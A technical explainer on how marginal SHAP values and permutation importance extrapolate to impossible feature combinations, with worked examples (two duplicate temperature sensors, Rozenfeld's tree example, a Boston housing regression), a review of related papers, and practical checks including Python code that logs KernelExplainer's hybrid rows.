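Even two versions of the same product can extrapolate differently. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions for new tables without further training. Aguilar and colleagues found that its predictions stayed within the range of the training outcomes, even on data they had transformed to make the true relationship linear. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, version 2 had a median $R^2$ of −1.34 on the high-answer rows. Version 2.5 reached 0.76 and followed the trend upwards, but gave the right whole number for only 7.8% of those rows.

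### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of extrapolation on permutation importance, an older method that scores a feature by shuffling its column and measuring how much the model's error increases. Each shuffled row keeps all its values except one, which comes from another row, so it is the same hybrid that SHAP builds when a single feature is absent. The scores measure a loss in accuracy over many rows, so they are not SHAP attributions, but both methods depend on the model's predictions for these hybrids.

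In the simulation, ten features took values between 0 and 1, and the outcome was

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise},$$

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ depended on each other, with a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows, fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and repeated the process 50 times.

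With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly. With so many rows and so little noise, it estimated the coefficients of the correlated pair with a standard error of about 0.02, so its predictions remained accurate at mismatched points.

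More data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, their correct rank was 4, counting up from the least important feature. At high correlations, their average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 rows, but never below 5.

Distant leaves explain why a forest gives weight to an irrelevant feature, but Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that such leaves do not explain why two correlated features with equal effects both gain importance. They suggest that the pair also carries a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on it more often and follow its effect more closely near the edges of the data. Correlation may therefore cause part of the forest's error by changing the fitted model, not just through extrapolation.

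Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with new software, again with 2,000 rows and 50 runs. They calculated each feature's true importance as the expected squared change in the outcome when the feature's value is redrawn from values that are plausible given the other features. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, this importance falls from 0.1667 when the features are independent to 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9, because each feature can then vary little once the other is known. The importance estimated by ordinary permutation stayed close to 0.1667 for the linear regression and the neural network, and rose for the forest.

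For the linear regression, the gap between 0.1667 and 0.0332 comes from two definitions of importance, much like the gap between marginal and conditional Shapley values. Borgonovo and colleagues attribute such gaps to extrapolation, but the linear regression predicts correctly at the shuffled points. The feature's importance is still 0.1667 there because shuffling moves the feature over its full range. Hooker and Mentch prove that permutation importance in a linear model depends only on the feature's coefficient and spread, so correlation doesn't affect it. Only the forest's rise above 0.1667 indicates a fault in the fitted model or its predictions.

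The same caution applies to *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for biased importance scores. In its simulations, permutation scores for correlated features are much higher than conditional permutation scores, while the two agree for independent features. *TRIP* attributes the difference to extrapolation inflating the permutation scores, but the two scores would differ even for a perfectly accurate model.

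Hooker and Mentch's neural networks inflated the importance of the correlated pair, but those of Borgonovo and colleagues did not, and had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 on new data. So inflation does not seem to be a fixed property of neural networks, and a network that happens to learn the right linear form can extrapolate well.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports a test that used Shapley values to explain outliers in synthetic data, where the correct explanation was known. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with minimal noise in the data, and two-thirds were wrong at a higher noise level. The model's outputs on hybrid rows had a very different distribution from its outputs on real data, and the calculation itself created outliers. When the absent features were drawn from their conditional distribution, the outputs matched those on real data.

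### The same fit with opposite attributions

Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The model is

$$f=b_0+b_1X_1+b_{12}X_1X_2,$$

where $X_1$ has a standard normal distribution and $X_2$ is 1 exactly when $X_1$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. With $b_0=0$, $b_1=1$ and $b_{12}=8$, the real data follow a line with slope 1 to the left of zero and slope 9 to the right. A negative $X_1$ with $X_2=1$ is impossible, as is a positive $X_1$ with $X_2=0$.

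The explained row is $(-3, 0)$, and its prediction is −3. The base value is $8/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 3.19$. For the coalition that keeps only $X_1$, SHAP fills in $X_2$ from the background rows. Half of those rows have $X_2 = 1$, so SHAP needs a prediction for the impossible input $(-3, 1)$.

A regression that uses the formula extends the steeper line and predicts $-3-24=-27$. A decision tree that splits first on $X_2$, and after that only on $X_1$, has no negative values of $X_1$ in its $X_2=1$ branch, so it uses the leaf with the smallest positive values of $X_1$ and predicts about 0. The two models agree on every row that can occur, assuming the tree's steps are fine enough to follow the lines.

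| Features kept | $v(S)$, linear extrapolation | $v(S)$, constant extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| $X_1$ | −15.00 | −1.50 |
| $X_2$ | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| both | −3.00 | −3.00 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the attribution of $X_2$:

$$\text{linear: }\tfrac12(-3+15)+\tfrac12(0-3.19)\approx 4.4,\qquad \text{constant: }\tfrac12(-3+1.5)+\tfrac12(-0.40-3.19)\approx -2.5.$$

The attribution of $X_1$ is −10.6 in the first explanation and −3.6 in the second. In both, the attributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up to −6.2, so SHAP's sum check passes. But $X_2$ raises the prediction in the first explanation and lowers it in the second.

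The positive sign comes from the −27. The coefficient of 8 has no effect on real rows with negative $X_1$, but it lowers $v(\{X_1\})$ by 12, and adding $X_2$ then appears to reverse that drop. Rozenfeld points out that with linear extrapolation this part of the attribution grows in proportion to $X_1$'s distance from zero, so a row with a more negative $X_1$ would get an even larger positive attribution for $X_2$.

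A third tree fits equally well while ignoring $X_2$, because the sign of $X_1$ determines $X_2$. In this tree, $X_2$ gets an attribution of 0 and $X_1$ gets the full −6.2. Rozenfeld notes that training could produce any of several such trees, depending on random variation in the data. Conditional Shapley values use only predictions for possible rows, so they would be about −4.2 for $X_1$ and −2.0 for $X_2$ in all three models. But this means $X_2$ would get a non-zero attribution even in the tree that never uses it.

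Janzing and colleagues' causal argument implies that all three pairs of marginal attributions are correct, each for its own program. That is a fair defence if the aim is to describe how the program responds to any possible input. It does not help someone who wants to use $X_2$'s attribution to learn how $X_2$ relates to the outcome, because no data from the real process could favour one of the values +4.4, −2.5 and 0 over the others.

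## How implausible predictions become extreme attributions

Suppose a table records the same temperature twice, from two sensors that always agree. Every real row then has $x_1=x_2$, where both features count degrees above or below normal. The background data are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model is

$$f=x_1+100\,(x_1-x_2).$$

In real rows the bracket is zero, so the model returns the temperature. For the explained row, (2, 2), it predicts 2. The base value is 0, the average of −1, 0 and 1.

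| Features kept | Inputs to the model | Predictions | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (2, −1), (2, 0), (2, 1) | 302, 202, 102 | 202 |
| $x_2$ | (−1, 2), (0, 2), (1, 2) | −301, −200, −99 | −200 |
| both | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

In the six hybrid rows the sensors disagree, which never happens in reality. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(202-0)+\tfrac12(2+200)=202,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(-200-0)+\tfrac12(2-202)=-200.$$

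The prediction is 2 above the base value, but SHAP explains it with two contributions about a hundred times that size. In the order where $x_1$ joins first, SHAP creates an average gap of 2 degrees between the sensors by setting the first to 2 while the second keeps its background values. The model multiplies this gap by 100, adding 200 to the average prediction. When $x_2$ joins, the gap closes and the extra 200 disappears, so $x_2$ gets −200.

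The size of the attributions depends on how far the explained row is from the background rows. With (1, 1) as the only background row, the attributions would be 101 and −100, and with (−1, −1) they would be 303 and −300. Small attributions don't guarantee that the predictions behind them were reasonable. With the full background and (0, 0) as the explained row, both attributions would be zero, but SHAP would still evaluate hybrid rows such as (0, −1) and (0, 1), whose predictions of 100 and −100 cancel in the average.

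### Why the excesses cancel

The efficiency axiom fixes the sum of the attributions at $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, and both values come from real rows. Hybrid rows therefore cannot change the total and can only move credit between features.

In the temperature model, the term $100(x_1-x_2)$ raises $v(\{1\})$ by 200 and lowers $v(\{2\})$ by 200. Each attribution depends on half the difference between these two values, so the term adds 200 to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracts 200 from that of $x_2$.

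The same happens with any number of features. Suppose the value of one mixed coalition $S$, containing $s$ of the $M$ features, is too high by $e$. From the Shapley formula, the attributions change by

$$+\frac{e}{s\binom{M}{s}}\ \text{for each feature in }S,\qquad -\frac{e}{(M-s)\binom{M}{s}}\ \text{for each feature outside }S.$$

The features in $S$ gain because $v(S)$ is added when one of them completes the coalition, and the other features lose because $v(S)$ is subtracted when one of them joins next. The total gain and the total loss both equal $e/\binom{M}{s}$.

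With 13 features, an excess of 1,000 in the coalition that keeps only one feature adds 77 to that feature's attribution and subtracts 6.4 from each of the other twelve. The same excess in a single coalition of six features adds only about 0.1 to each member. But a mismatched pair rarely affects just one coalition, since half of all coalitions contain only one of its two features. If the temperature model had eleven more features that did not interact with the sensors, the sensors' attributions would still be 202 and −200, because in every order the first sensor added would create the mismatch and the second would remove it.

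Large attributions of opposite sign on two closely related features are therefore a reason for suspicion. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative value, and describes this as a weakness that makes SHAP feature rankings hard to trust. From the 25 highest-ranked features, the paper dropped the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair, unless that member was in the top ten. It made this exception because removing a top-ten feature often made the model less accurate. But the exception could also keep both features in a pair like the two sensors. Their absolute attributions, averaged over many rows, are in the ratio 101 to 100, so both could easily reach the top ten.

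Opposite signs can also reflect a relationship in the data, so they do not prove extrapolation. A model of stroke risk, for example, might depend on the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure, which varies among real patients. Raising one pressure would then affect the prediction much like lowering the other, so the two could receive opposite attributions.

### The same predictions with ordinary attributions

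The simpler model $g=x_1$ makes the same prediction as $f$ for every real row, including 2 for the explained row. Keeping $x_1$ gives 2 for every background row, and keeping only $x_2$ gives −1, 0 and 1, which average 0. Its attributions are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Both models have the form $x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$, and their predictions for real rows are the same for any value of $c$. The attributions of the explained row are $2+2c$ and $-2c$.

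| Model | $c$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f=101x_1-100x_2$ | 100 | 202 | −200 |
| $g=x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| average of the sensors | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Any two numbers that add up to 2 are the attributions of some model in this family. The data support the last three pairs no better than 202 and −200, even though those three look reasonable. Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, would be 1 and 1 for every model in the table.

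All these models are additive, meaning that each is a sum of functions of one feature at a time. For such models, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its own function's value minus that function's average. Here the two values are 101 × 2 and −100 × 2, which can be calculated from the formula for $f$ without building any hybrid rows. The problem can therefore also be described in terms of the coefficients. The data require the two coefficients to add up to 1 but do not determine either one, so choosing them is equivalent to choosing the prediction for an impossible row such as (2, −1).

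A fitting method that penalises the squares of the coefficients will sensibly give each sensor a coefficient of 0.5. Exact duplicates are also easy to find and remove. Near-duplicates are more troublesome, because noise in the outcomes can give an unpenalised regression large coefficients of opposite sign.

With near-duplicates, accuracy on real rows does limit the damage. Take two standardised features with correlation $\rho$ and a model containing the term $c\,(x_1-x_2)$. In real rows this term has a standard deviation of $c\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. When the explained row has the value $x$ for both features, the term adds $cx$ to one attribution and subtracts $cx$ from the other. The ratio of the two effects is

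$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

For $x=2$, the ratio is about 14 at a correlation of 0.99 and about 141 at 0.9999. A term that typically changes real predictions by one unit can therefore change each attribution by about 14 or 141 units. The ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Much weaker correlations can still cause problems if the model behaves differently away from the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* reports a simulation with two features whose correlation was 0.85 and an outcome equal to $x_1$. One model returned $x_1$ everywhere, while the other returned $x_1$ but added $5x_2$ outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data. Both had a reported test error of 0. For the first model, $x_1$ had the larger absolute marginal attribution in all 500 explained rows, but for the second, $x_2$ did in more than half of them.

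The same work proves that such changes have no general limit. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside a region that excludes some of the data, no fixed multiple of $\delta$ bounds the difference between their marginal coalition values. The proof also covers conditional values, because some real rows lie outside the region and the models can differ there. Marginal values can differ even when two models agree on every row that can occur, as with the two temperature models, whose marginal coalition values differ by 200.

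### A regression on Boston housing data

The temperature model's coefficient of 100 is artificial, but an ordinary fitted regression can produce attributions just as extreme. The Boston housing data cover 506 census tracts, according to RDocumentation's *Housing data for 506 census tracts of Boston*, and the outcome is the median value of owner-occupied homes in thousands of dollars. The highest value is 50, and the University of Toronto's *The Boston Housing Dataset* (1996) notes that the data seem to be capped there.

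Borgonovo and colleagues trained several models on 80% of the tracts, tested them on the rest, and kept the three that performed best.

| Model | Test $R^2$ | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with pairwise interactions | 0.92 | $1,820 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | $2,700 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | $2,400 |

The regression was the most accurate of the three, but only its SHAP attributions went wrong. The largest were for TAX, the property-tax rate, and RAD, an index of access to major highways. TAX attributions ranged from just below 0 to 448 ($448,000), about nine times the highest home value in the data. RAD attributions ranged from about −400 (−$400,000) to just under 10.

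The TAX attribution of 448 belonged to a tract that Borgonovo and colleagues call house 63. Its actual home value was 8.8 ($8,800) and the regression predicted 6.0 ($6,000), so the prediction itself was only $2,800 too low. But when they plotted the predictions SHAP had used for this tract, several were far outside the range of real home values, including one of about −1000, or minus a million dollars.

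An attribution averages over many changes in prediction, so one stray prediction could not have produced an attribution of 448. Either many of those changes must have been several hundred thousand dollars, or fewer must have been even larger.

The other features had to offset almost all of the TAX attribution. The mean home value in the data is about 22.5. If the base value was close to that, the attributions for house 63 had to add up to about 6.0 − 22.5 = −16.5, so the twelve features other than TAX must have contributed about −465 in total. Even if house 63 also had the lowest RAD attribution, about −400, the remaining eleven features had to contribute another −65 or so.

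The strong correlation between TAX and RAD, about 0.91, may explain why they were the features affected. In all 132 tracts where RAD has its highest value, 24, TAX is exactly 666. In every other tract, RAD is 8 or less. SHAP can easily combine a RAD of 24 with a TAX of 300, which no tract in the data has. If the regression includes every pair of the 13 features, it has 92 coefficients fitted to about 405 tracts. Products such as RAD times crime rate and TAX times crime rate can then have large coefficients that nearly cancel in real tracts but not in hybrid ones. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the fitted coefficients.

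Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall on the neural network and the random forest, although it still inflated the network's permutation importances for TAX and RAD. The forest could not have produced an attribution as large as 448, because its predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes, which lie between 0 and 50. Adding a feature to a coalition can therefore change the coalition's value by at most 50, so no attribution can exceed 50 in size. The network's predictions are not guaranteed to stay within that range, so its result is evidence about this particular fit.

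This is one regression on one small dataset, so we can't infer from it how often such attributions occur in practice. Borgonovo and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of how strongly extrapolation affects SHAP. But the example does show that a model with high test accuracy can have attributions far outside the range of possible outcomes, even when nobody has tampered with it.

Limits on a model's output can also make the problem harder to notice. Suppose the temperature model's output passes through the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, to give the probability that a machine will fail. The base value becomes 0.50 and the prediction for the explained row becomes 0.88. The hybrid predictions, which ranged from −301 to 302, are now all almost exactly 0 or 1. The attributions are 0.69 for $x_1$ and −0.31 for $x_2$, whereas applying the same logistic function to $g$ would give 0.38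 and 0. Neither explanation looks strange, and a check only for attributions larger than the possible range of predictions would miss the problem in the first one.

### When attributions can take almost any value

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a more general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask what a person learns from an explanation after seeing the prediction. At first, the person knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction rules out every function in the class that gives a different value for the explained row, and the attributions may rule out more.

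An explanation counts as informative if it makes the set of functions the model could be less complex. Günther and colleagues measure the set's complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on randomly drawn data points. If the functions still possible after the explanation can match random labels as well as the original set could, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model behaves on real data.

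Their example again has two features that are always equal. The data are spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A grid divides the square into equal cells, and each function is constant within a cell, with values between −1 and 1 and an average of 0 over the data. If $p$ is the prediction for the explained row, its marginal attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(p+v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(p-v(\{1\})+v(\{2\})\bigr).$$

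Keeping $x_1$ fixes the horizontal position, so $v(\{1\})$ is the function's average over the vertical strip of cells through the point being explained. Similarly, $v(\{2\})$ is its average over the horizontal strip. The two strips meet on the diagonal, and their other cells lie off it, where there are no data. Changing the function in those cells changes the attributions without changing any of its predictions on the data.

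For example, in a ten-by-ten grid with a prediction of 0.5, each strip has nine cells off the diagonal. If the function is 1 in the vertical strip's nine cells and −1 in the horizontal strip's nine, the coalition values are 0.95 and −0.85, and the attributions are 1.15 and −0.65. Swapping the two strips' values swaps the attributions, and intermediate values can produce any pair of attributions between these extremes that sums to 0.5. A wider range of function values would allow a wider range of attributions.

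For any function in this class, there is therefore another that makes the same predictions on the diagonal, where the real data lie, and has the attributions that the person received. The attributions rule out no pattern of predictions on real data that the prediction itself had not already ruled out, so they are uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. An adversary could misuse this freedom to make a model look harmless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) also note this risk in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

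The result depends on strong assumptions. The data must lie exactly on a line, the attributions must be marginal, and the class must let a function take any allowed value off the diagonal, whatever values it takes on the diagonal. The person must also know nothing else about the model, such as a limit on how fast its predictions can change. With such a limit, predictions in cells near the diagonal would have to be similar to the real predictions beside them, and only predictions further away could differ greatly. For the two temperature models, knowing that the prediction never changes by more than 2 per degree would rule out $f$.

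The requirement that functions average 0 over the data also matters. Without it, a person could subtract the attributions from the prediction to find the model's average, and so rule out every function with a different average. Günther and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP is informative for grid functions when the data fill the whole square, so their two grid results differ in more than the location of the data. Still, if the data filled the square, the strips would contain real rows, and an arbitrary value in one of their cells would change predictions that someone could compare with real outcomes.

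Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the features are independent. Apart from the model's average, the attributions depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the explained row. With continuous features, a randomly drawn row has zero probability of doing so. A deep enough tree can therefore predict differently at those inputs than at nearby data points. Trees with a fixed maximum depth cannot do this everywhere, and SHAP is informative for them.

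Their definition is so strict that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose parts are trees of unlimited depth, although in an additive model each attribution is exactly the feature's own contribution, measured from its average. An attribution can therefore be correct for the explained row and still count as uninformative, because it doesn't restrict the model's predictions elsewhere. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only concern one prediction. They reply that SHAP uses the model's behaviour in other parts of the input space, so its results ought to reveal something about that behaviour. The diagonal example is more relevant to extrapolation, because its attributions depend on cells far from any data.

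Günther and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider make SHAP values informative by also reporting a region around the explained row and a limit $\varepsilon_j$ on how much each feature's attribution varies within it. Since the attributions and the base value add up to the prediction, the prediction cannot vary by more than the sum of these limits inside the region. They prove that the explanation is then informative if the region has positive probability and the limits are small enough.

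This would help with the temperature model $f$. Between the real rows (2, 2) and (2.1, 2.1), the prediction rises by 0.1, while the attribution of $x_1$ rises by 10.1 and that of $x_2$ falls by 10. These large changes would show up in the reported limits. In the grid example, however, all real rows in the same diagonal cell share the same two strips, so their attributions are identical. The provider could truthfully report limits of zero for that cell, whatever values the function takes off the diagonal.

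## Checking the predictions behind an attribution

An attribution is a weighted sum of model predictions, nearly all of them for hybrid rows that the user never sees. The cheapest way to check it is to look at those predictions. In the temperature example, real rows have predictions between −1 and 2, so a prediction of 302 for a hybrid row stands out at once. The check has four steps:

1. Save every hybrid row that SHAP builds for the explained row, along with the model's prediction for it.
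2. Plot these predictions on the same axis as the predictions for real rows.
3. Count how many fall outside the range of the real predictions, and how many are physically impossible, such as a negative price.
4. Trace the most extreme ones to the coalition and background row that produced them.

### Saving the hybrid rows

SHAP's KernelExplainer accepts any prediction function, so a user can give it one that keeps a copy of its inputs and outputs:

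```python
log = []

def logged_predict(X):
    y = model.predict(X)
    log.append((np.array(X), np.array(y)))
    return y

explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(logged_predict, background)
log.clear()
phi = explainer.shap_values(row)
```

Creating a KernelExplainer runs the model on the background data, so the code empties the log before the explanation starts. The first entry after that is the explained row, and the rest are hybrids. With 20 features and 100 background rows, the 208,800 hybrid rows take up about 33 megabytes.

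The log does not record each row's coalition, but KernelExplainer keeps that information in its attributes until the next explanation overwrites them. `synth_data` holds the hybrid rows, `maskMatrix` the coalitions, `y` the predictions and `ey` their averages. The rows are in blocks, one per coalition, with the background rows in the same order within each block, so a row's position identifies both its coalition and its background row.

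The same wrapper works for SHAP's permutation explainer, which also passes its hybrid rows through the model function. With this explainer, the user has to work out each row's coalition by checking which columns match the explained row. This is easy with continuous features, but 0/1 columns often match by chance.

The wrapper does not work for SHAP's TreeExplainer, which runs in compiled code, so the user has to build the hybrid rows for the interventional version separately. With 13 features and 100 background rows, that means 819,000 hybrid rows, which is manageable because trees predict quickly. The path-dependent version has no hybrid rows to save.

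Other tools offer similar access. The R package *kernelshap* accepts a custom prediction function through its `pred_fun` argument. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that mainly computes conditional Shapley values. The package's `keep_samp_for_vS` option, which is off by default, returns the samples behind each coalition's value, according to the help page *get_output_args_default*. According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, Amazon's hosted service SageMaker Clarify sends its hybrid rows to the container that runs the model. A user can log them there.

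### Comparing hybrid and real predictions

The count in step 3 depends on the choice of range. Home values in the Boston data stop at 50, apparently because of a cap, so a hybrid prediction of 55 may be reasonable, but a negative home value is impossible. Even a prediction well above the observed range doesn't prove that the input is unrealistic. A flat could match both the largest size and the most central address in a dataset, and its rent might rightly exceed all the others. For borderline cases, the user has to look at the row or measure its distance from the data.

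A difference in the shape of the two distributions is harder to interpret. Each hybrid row takes some of its values from the explained row, so the hybrids' predictions tend to shift towards that row's prediction, even if every hybrid is realistic. Pooling the hybrids of many randomly chosen explained rows removes this shift. If the features were independent, the pooled hybrids would have the same distribution as real rows, and their predictions would have the same distribution as the predictions for real rows.

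When features are dependent, the two distributions can differ even if the model is correct everywhere. For example, if the correct model is $x_1+x_2$ and the two features are standardised with a correlation of 0.9, its predictions have a variance of 3.8 on real rows but 2 on hybrid rows, which take the two values from different people.

*Individual conditional expectation* plots are an early version of this comparison. Each curve shows how the model's prediction for one real row changes as one feature varies, and a dot marks the row's real value for that feature. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) simulated 1,000 rows in which two features were never both positive, and fitted a random forest. The forest's curves extended into the region where both features were positive, apparently continuing a polynomial pattern from elsewhere in the data. The curves looked normal there, and only the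 absence of dots showed that the forest was extrapolating.

The most extreme prediction traced in step 4 is not always the most influential, because SHAP gives each very small or very large coalition more weight than each mid-sized one. Small effects can still add up because there are many mid-sized coalitions. With 13 features, for example, there are 1,716 coalitions of six.

The out-of-range predictions are therefore worth grouping by the pairs of features that their coalitions split. In the temperature example, all six come from splitting the two sensors. The largest, 302, comes from combining $x_1=2$ from the explained row with $x_2=-1$ from a background row.

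If most of the extreme predictions come from splitting the same pair of features, giving that pair one joint attribution avoids those predictions. The two sensors would then share an attribution of 2. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), which covers rejected loan applications, suggests joint attributions for strongly correlated predictors because the fitted model is unreliable outside the "data envelope".

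### Shuffling one feature in the Boston data

Borgonovo and colleagues compared real and artificial predictions from their Boston regression, the model that gave house 63 a TAX attribution of 448. They shuffled ZN, the share of residential land zoned for large lots, and measured how much the model's mean squared error increased. This tests some of the hybrid rows that SHAP evaluates, those in which only ZN is absent.

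Shuffling the ZN column raised the error by about 220, which made ZN the most important feature. Home values have a variance of about 84, so a model that ignored all 13 features and always predicted the mean would have a much smaller error, about 84. A plot of the predictions showed that the error rose so much because shuffling had given them a heavy tail of extreme values.

Borgonovo and colleagues then tried two ways of restricting the shuffle. Both first replace each feature's values with *normal scores*, which keep the values' ranking but follow a standard normal distribution.

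- *Gaussian conditional model reliance* predicts each tract's ZN score from the scores of its other features. It shuffles only the residuals (the parts that the other features do not predict), adds them back to the predicted scores, and converts the results to ZN values. Each tract therefore gets a value that is plausible for a tract of its kind.
- *Gaussian knockoffs* replace the ZN scores with an artificial copy, which is then converted back in the same way. The method generates the copy so that exchanging it with the original would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.

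With the first method, ZN's importance fell from about 220 to 0.72, and the crime rate's fell from about 95 to 0.65. The heavy tail of predictions also shrank, and RAD and TAX became the most important features. With knockoffs, ZN's importance fell only to 54.

Some of this drop would occur with any model, since a restricted shuffle changes ZN less and so has less effect. The extreme predicted home values are better evidence of extrapolation than the scores, because a change in the definition of importance would not explain them.

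The difference between 0.72 and 54 is also a reason to be cautious about the restrictions. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that both methods work as intended if the normal scores follow a joint normal distribution. The Boston data don't meet this condition, because every tract with the highest RAD value has the same TAX value. Some of the restricted rows may still be unrealistic, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of ZN's true importance.

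### Warning signs in the attributions alone

A reader who has only the finished explanation can still compare the largest attribution with the width of the model's output range. If every prediction behind an attribution lies within that range, the attribution cannot exceed its width, as with the Boston forest. If SHAP evaluated all the coalitions, a larger attribution proves that some of the predictions behind it were outside the range. In the temperature example, real predictions span 3 degrees, but the attributions are 202 and −200.

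The reader can also measure how much the attributions cancel:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j|\phi_j|}{|f(x)-\phi_0|}.$$

This cancellation ratio is 1 if all the attributions have the same sign, and grows as positive and negative ones offset each other. In the temperature example it is 402/2, or 201. For house 63 it is at least about 55, given the estimated base value. The ratio has not been tested as a statistic, so there is no threshold above which an explanation counts as bad.

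A high ratio can be harmless. If the prediction happens to be close to the base value, the denominator is tiny, and even small attributions produce a large ratio. Genuine opposing effects can do the same. Suppose a model predicts monthly rent as

$$500+10\times\text{area}-50\times\text{distance},$$

with area in square metres and distance from the centre in kilometres. The average flat has 70 square metres, is 4 kilometres out and costs 1,000. A flat of 110 square metres that is 11.9 kilometres out costs 1,005. Its attributions, coefficient × (value − mean), are 400 for area and −395 for distance, so the ratio is 159, almost as high as for the sensors. But if flats of every size exist at every distance, all the hybrid rows are realistic and the explanation is sound.

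The two warning signs are more useful together. If rents range from 400 to 2,000, neither attribution for the flat exceeds that range, whereas both sensor attributions far exceed their own range. When only the ratio is high, the next step is to check whether the large opposing attributions belong to features that depend on each other. If they do, the saved predictions can show whether the model extrapolated badly.

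### Extrapolated predictions that look ordinary

All these checks look for extreme numbers, and a model can extrapolate without producing any. Suppose the temperature model clips its output to the observed range, so that it returns −1 for anything lower and 2 for anything higher. Its predictions for the real rows don't change. The three hybrid predictions with $x_1$ kept all become 2, and the three with $x_2$ kept all become −1. The coalition values are then 0, 2, −1 and 2, which gives

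$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2+1)=2.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=-0.5.$$

| Model | Hybrid predictions out of range | Attributions | Largest attribution / range | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1+100(x_1-x_2)$ | 6 of 6 | 202, −200 | 67 | 201 |
| $f$, clipped | 0 of 6 | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| $g=x_1$ | 0 of 6 | 2, 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The clipped model passes every check, yet its attributions still come from rows in which the two sensors disagree. The largest attribution that $x_1$ could get from any model with these real predictions and this range is 2.5. A careful user might notice that the hybrid predictions are all at the two ends of the range, but smoother models would not show such an obvious pattern.

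If the attributions change a lot when they are recalculated from clipped predictions, the original attributions depended on out-of-range values. Clipping does not repair the explanation, because the clipped predictions are still for the same impossible rows.

A random forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training outcomes, so a count of such predictions will always be zero. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), a revised version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, describes extrapolation mainly as a source of bias in forests and of variability in neural networks. The count cannot detect a biased prediction that falls within the range.

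Single trees have the same problem. In Rozenfeld's example, one tree predicts about 0 for an impossible input. That value is unremarkable, yet Rozenfeld describes the resulting division of credit as seemingly arbitrary.

For classifiers, the result can depend on whether the user saves probabilities or log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. In the machine-failure version of the temperature model, the real rows have probabilities between 0.27 and 0.88. The hybrid probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, outside this observed range but within the possible range of 0 to 1. Likewise, the attribution of 0.69 for $x_1$ is larger than the width of the observed range, 0.61, but smaller than that of the possible range, 1. Neither comparison would reveal a problem if the classifier also gave real rows probabilities near 0 and 1, as many do. In log-odds, the hybrid predictions range from −301 to 302, while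 those for real rows range from −1 to 2.

TreeExplainer explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds by default, but scikit-learn's forest classifiers in probabilities. If the model has a raw score, it is best to save that, because software rounds extreme probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, which makes their log-odds infinite. KernelExplainer's "logit" setting doesn't solve this, because it converts only the coalition averages, and the model still returns probabilities for individual rows. Large log-odds can also exaggerate a problem, since going from 10 to 20 changes the probability by less than 0.0001.

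### Telling sampling noise from extrapolation

KernelSHAP can also produce strange attributions when it samples too few coalitions. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024) explained the same row of a dry bean dataset three times with identical settings and got a different set of top four features each time. Over 20 runs with 200 coalitions each, the Jaccard similarity of the selected features was 0.74, where 1 would mean that every run chose the same ones.

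Extrapolation does not vary in this way. The calculation for the two sensors uses all four coalitions, so every run returns 202 and −200. To tell the two problems apart, a user can repeat the explanation with more coalitions while keeping the model, the explained row and the background rows fixed. If a large attribution shrinks or changes sign from run to run, sampling noise is at least part of the cause. If it settles at a large value, more sampling won't help, and the next step is to check the saved predictions. Both problems can occur at once, because coalition values in the hundreds also make the estimates noisier.

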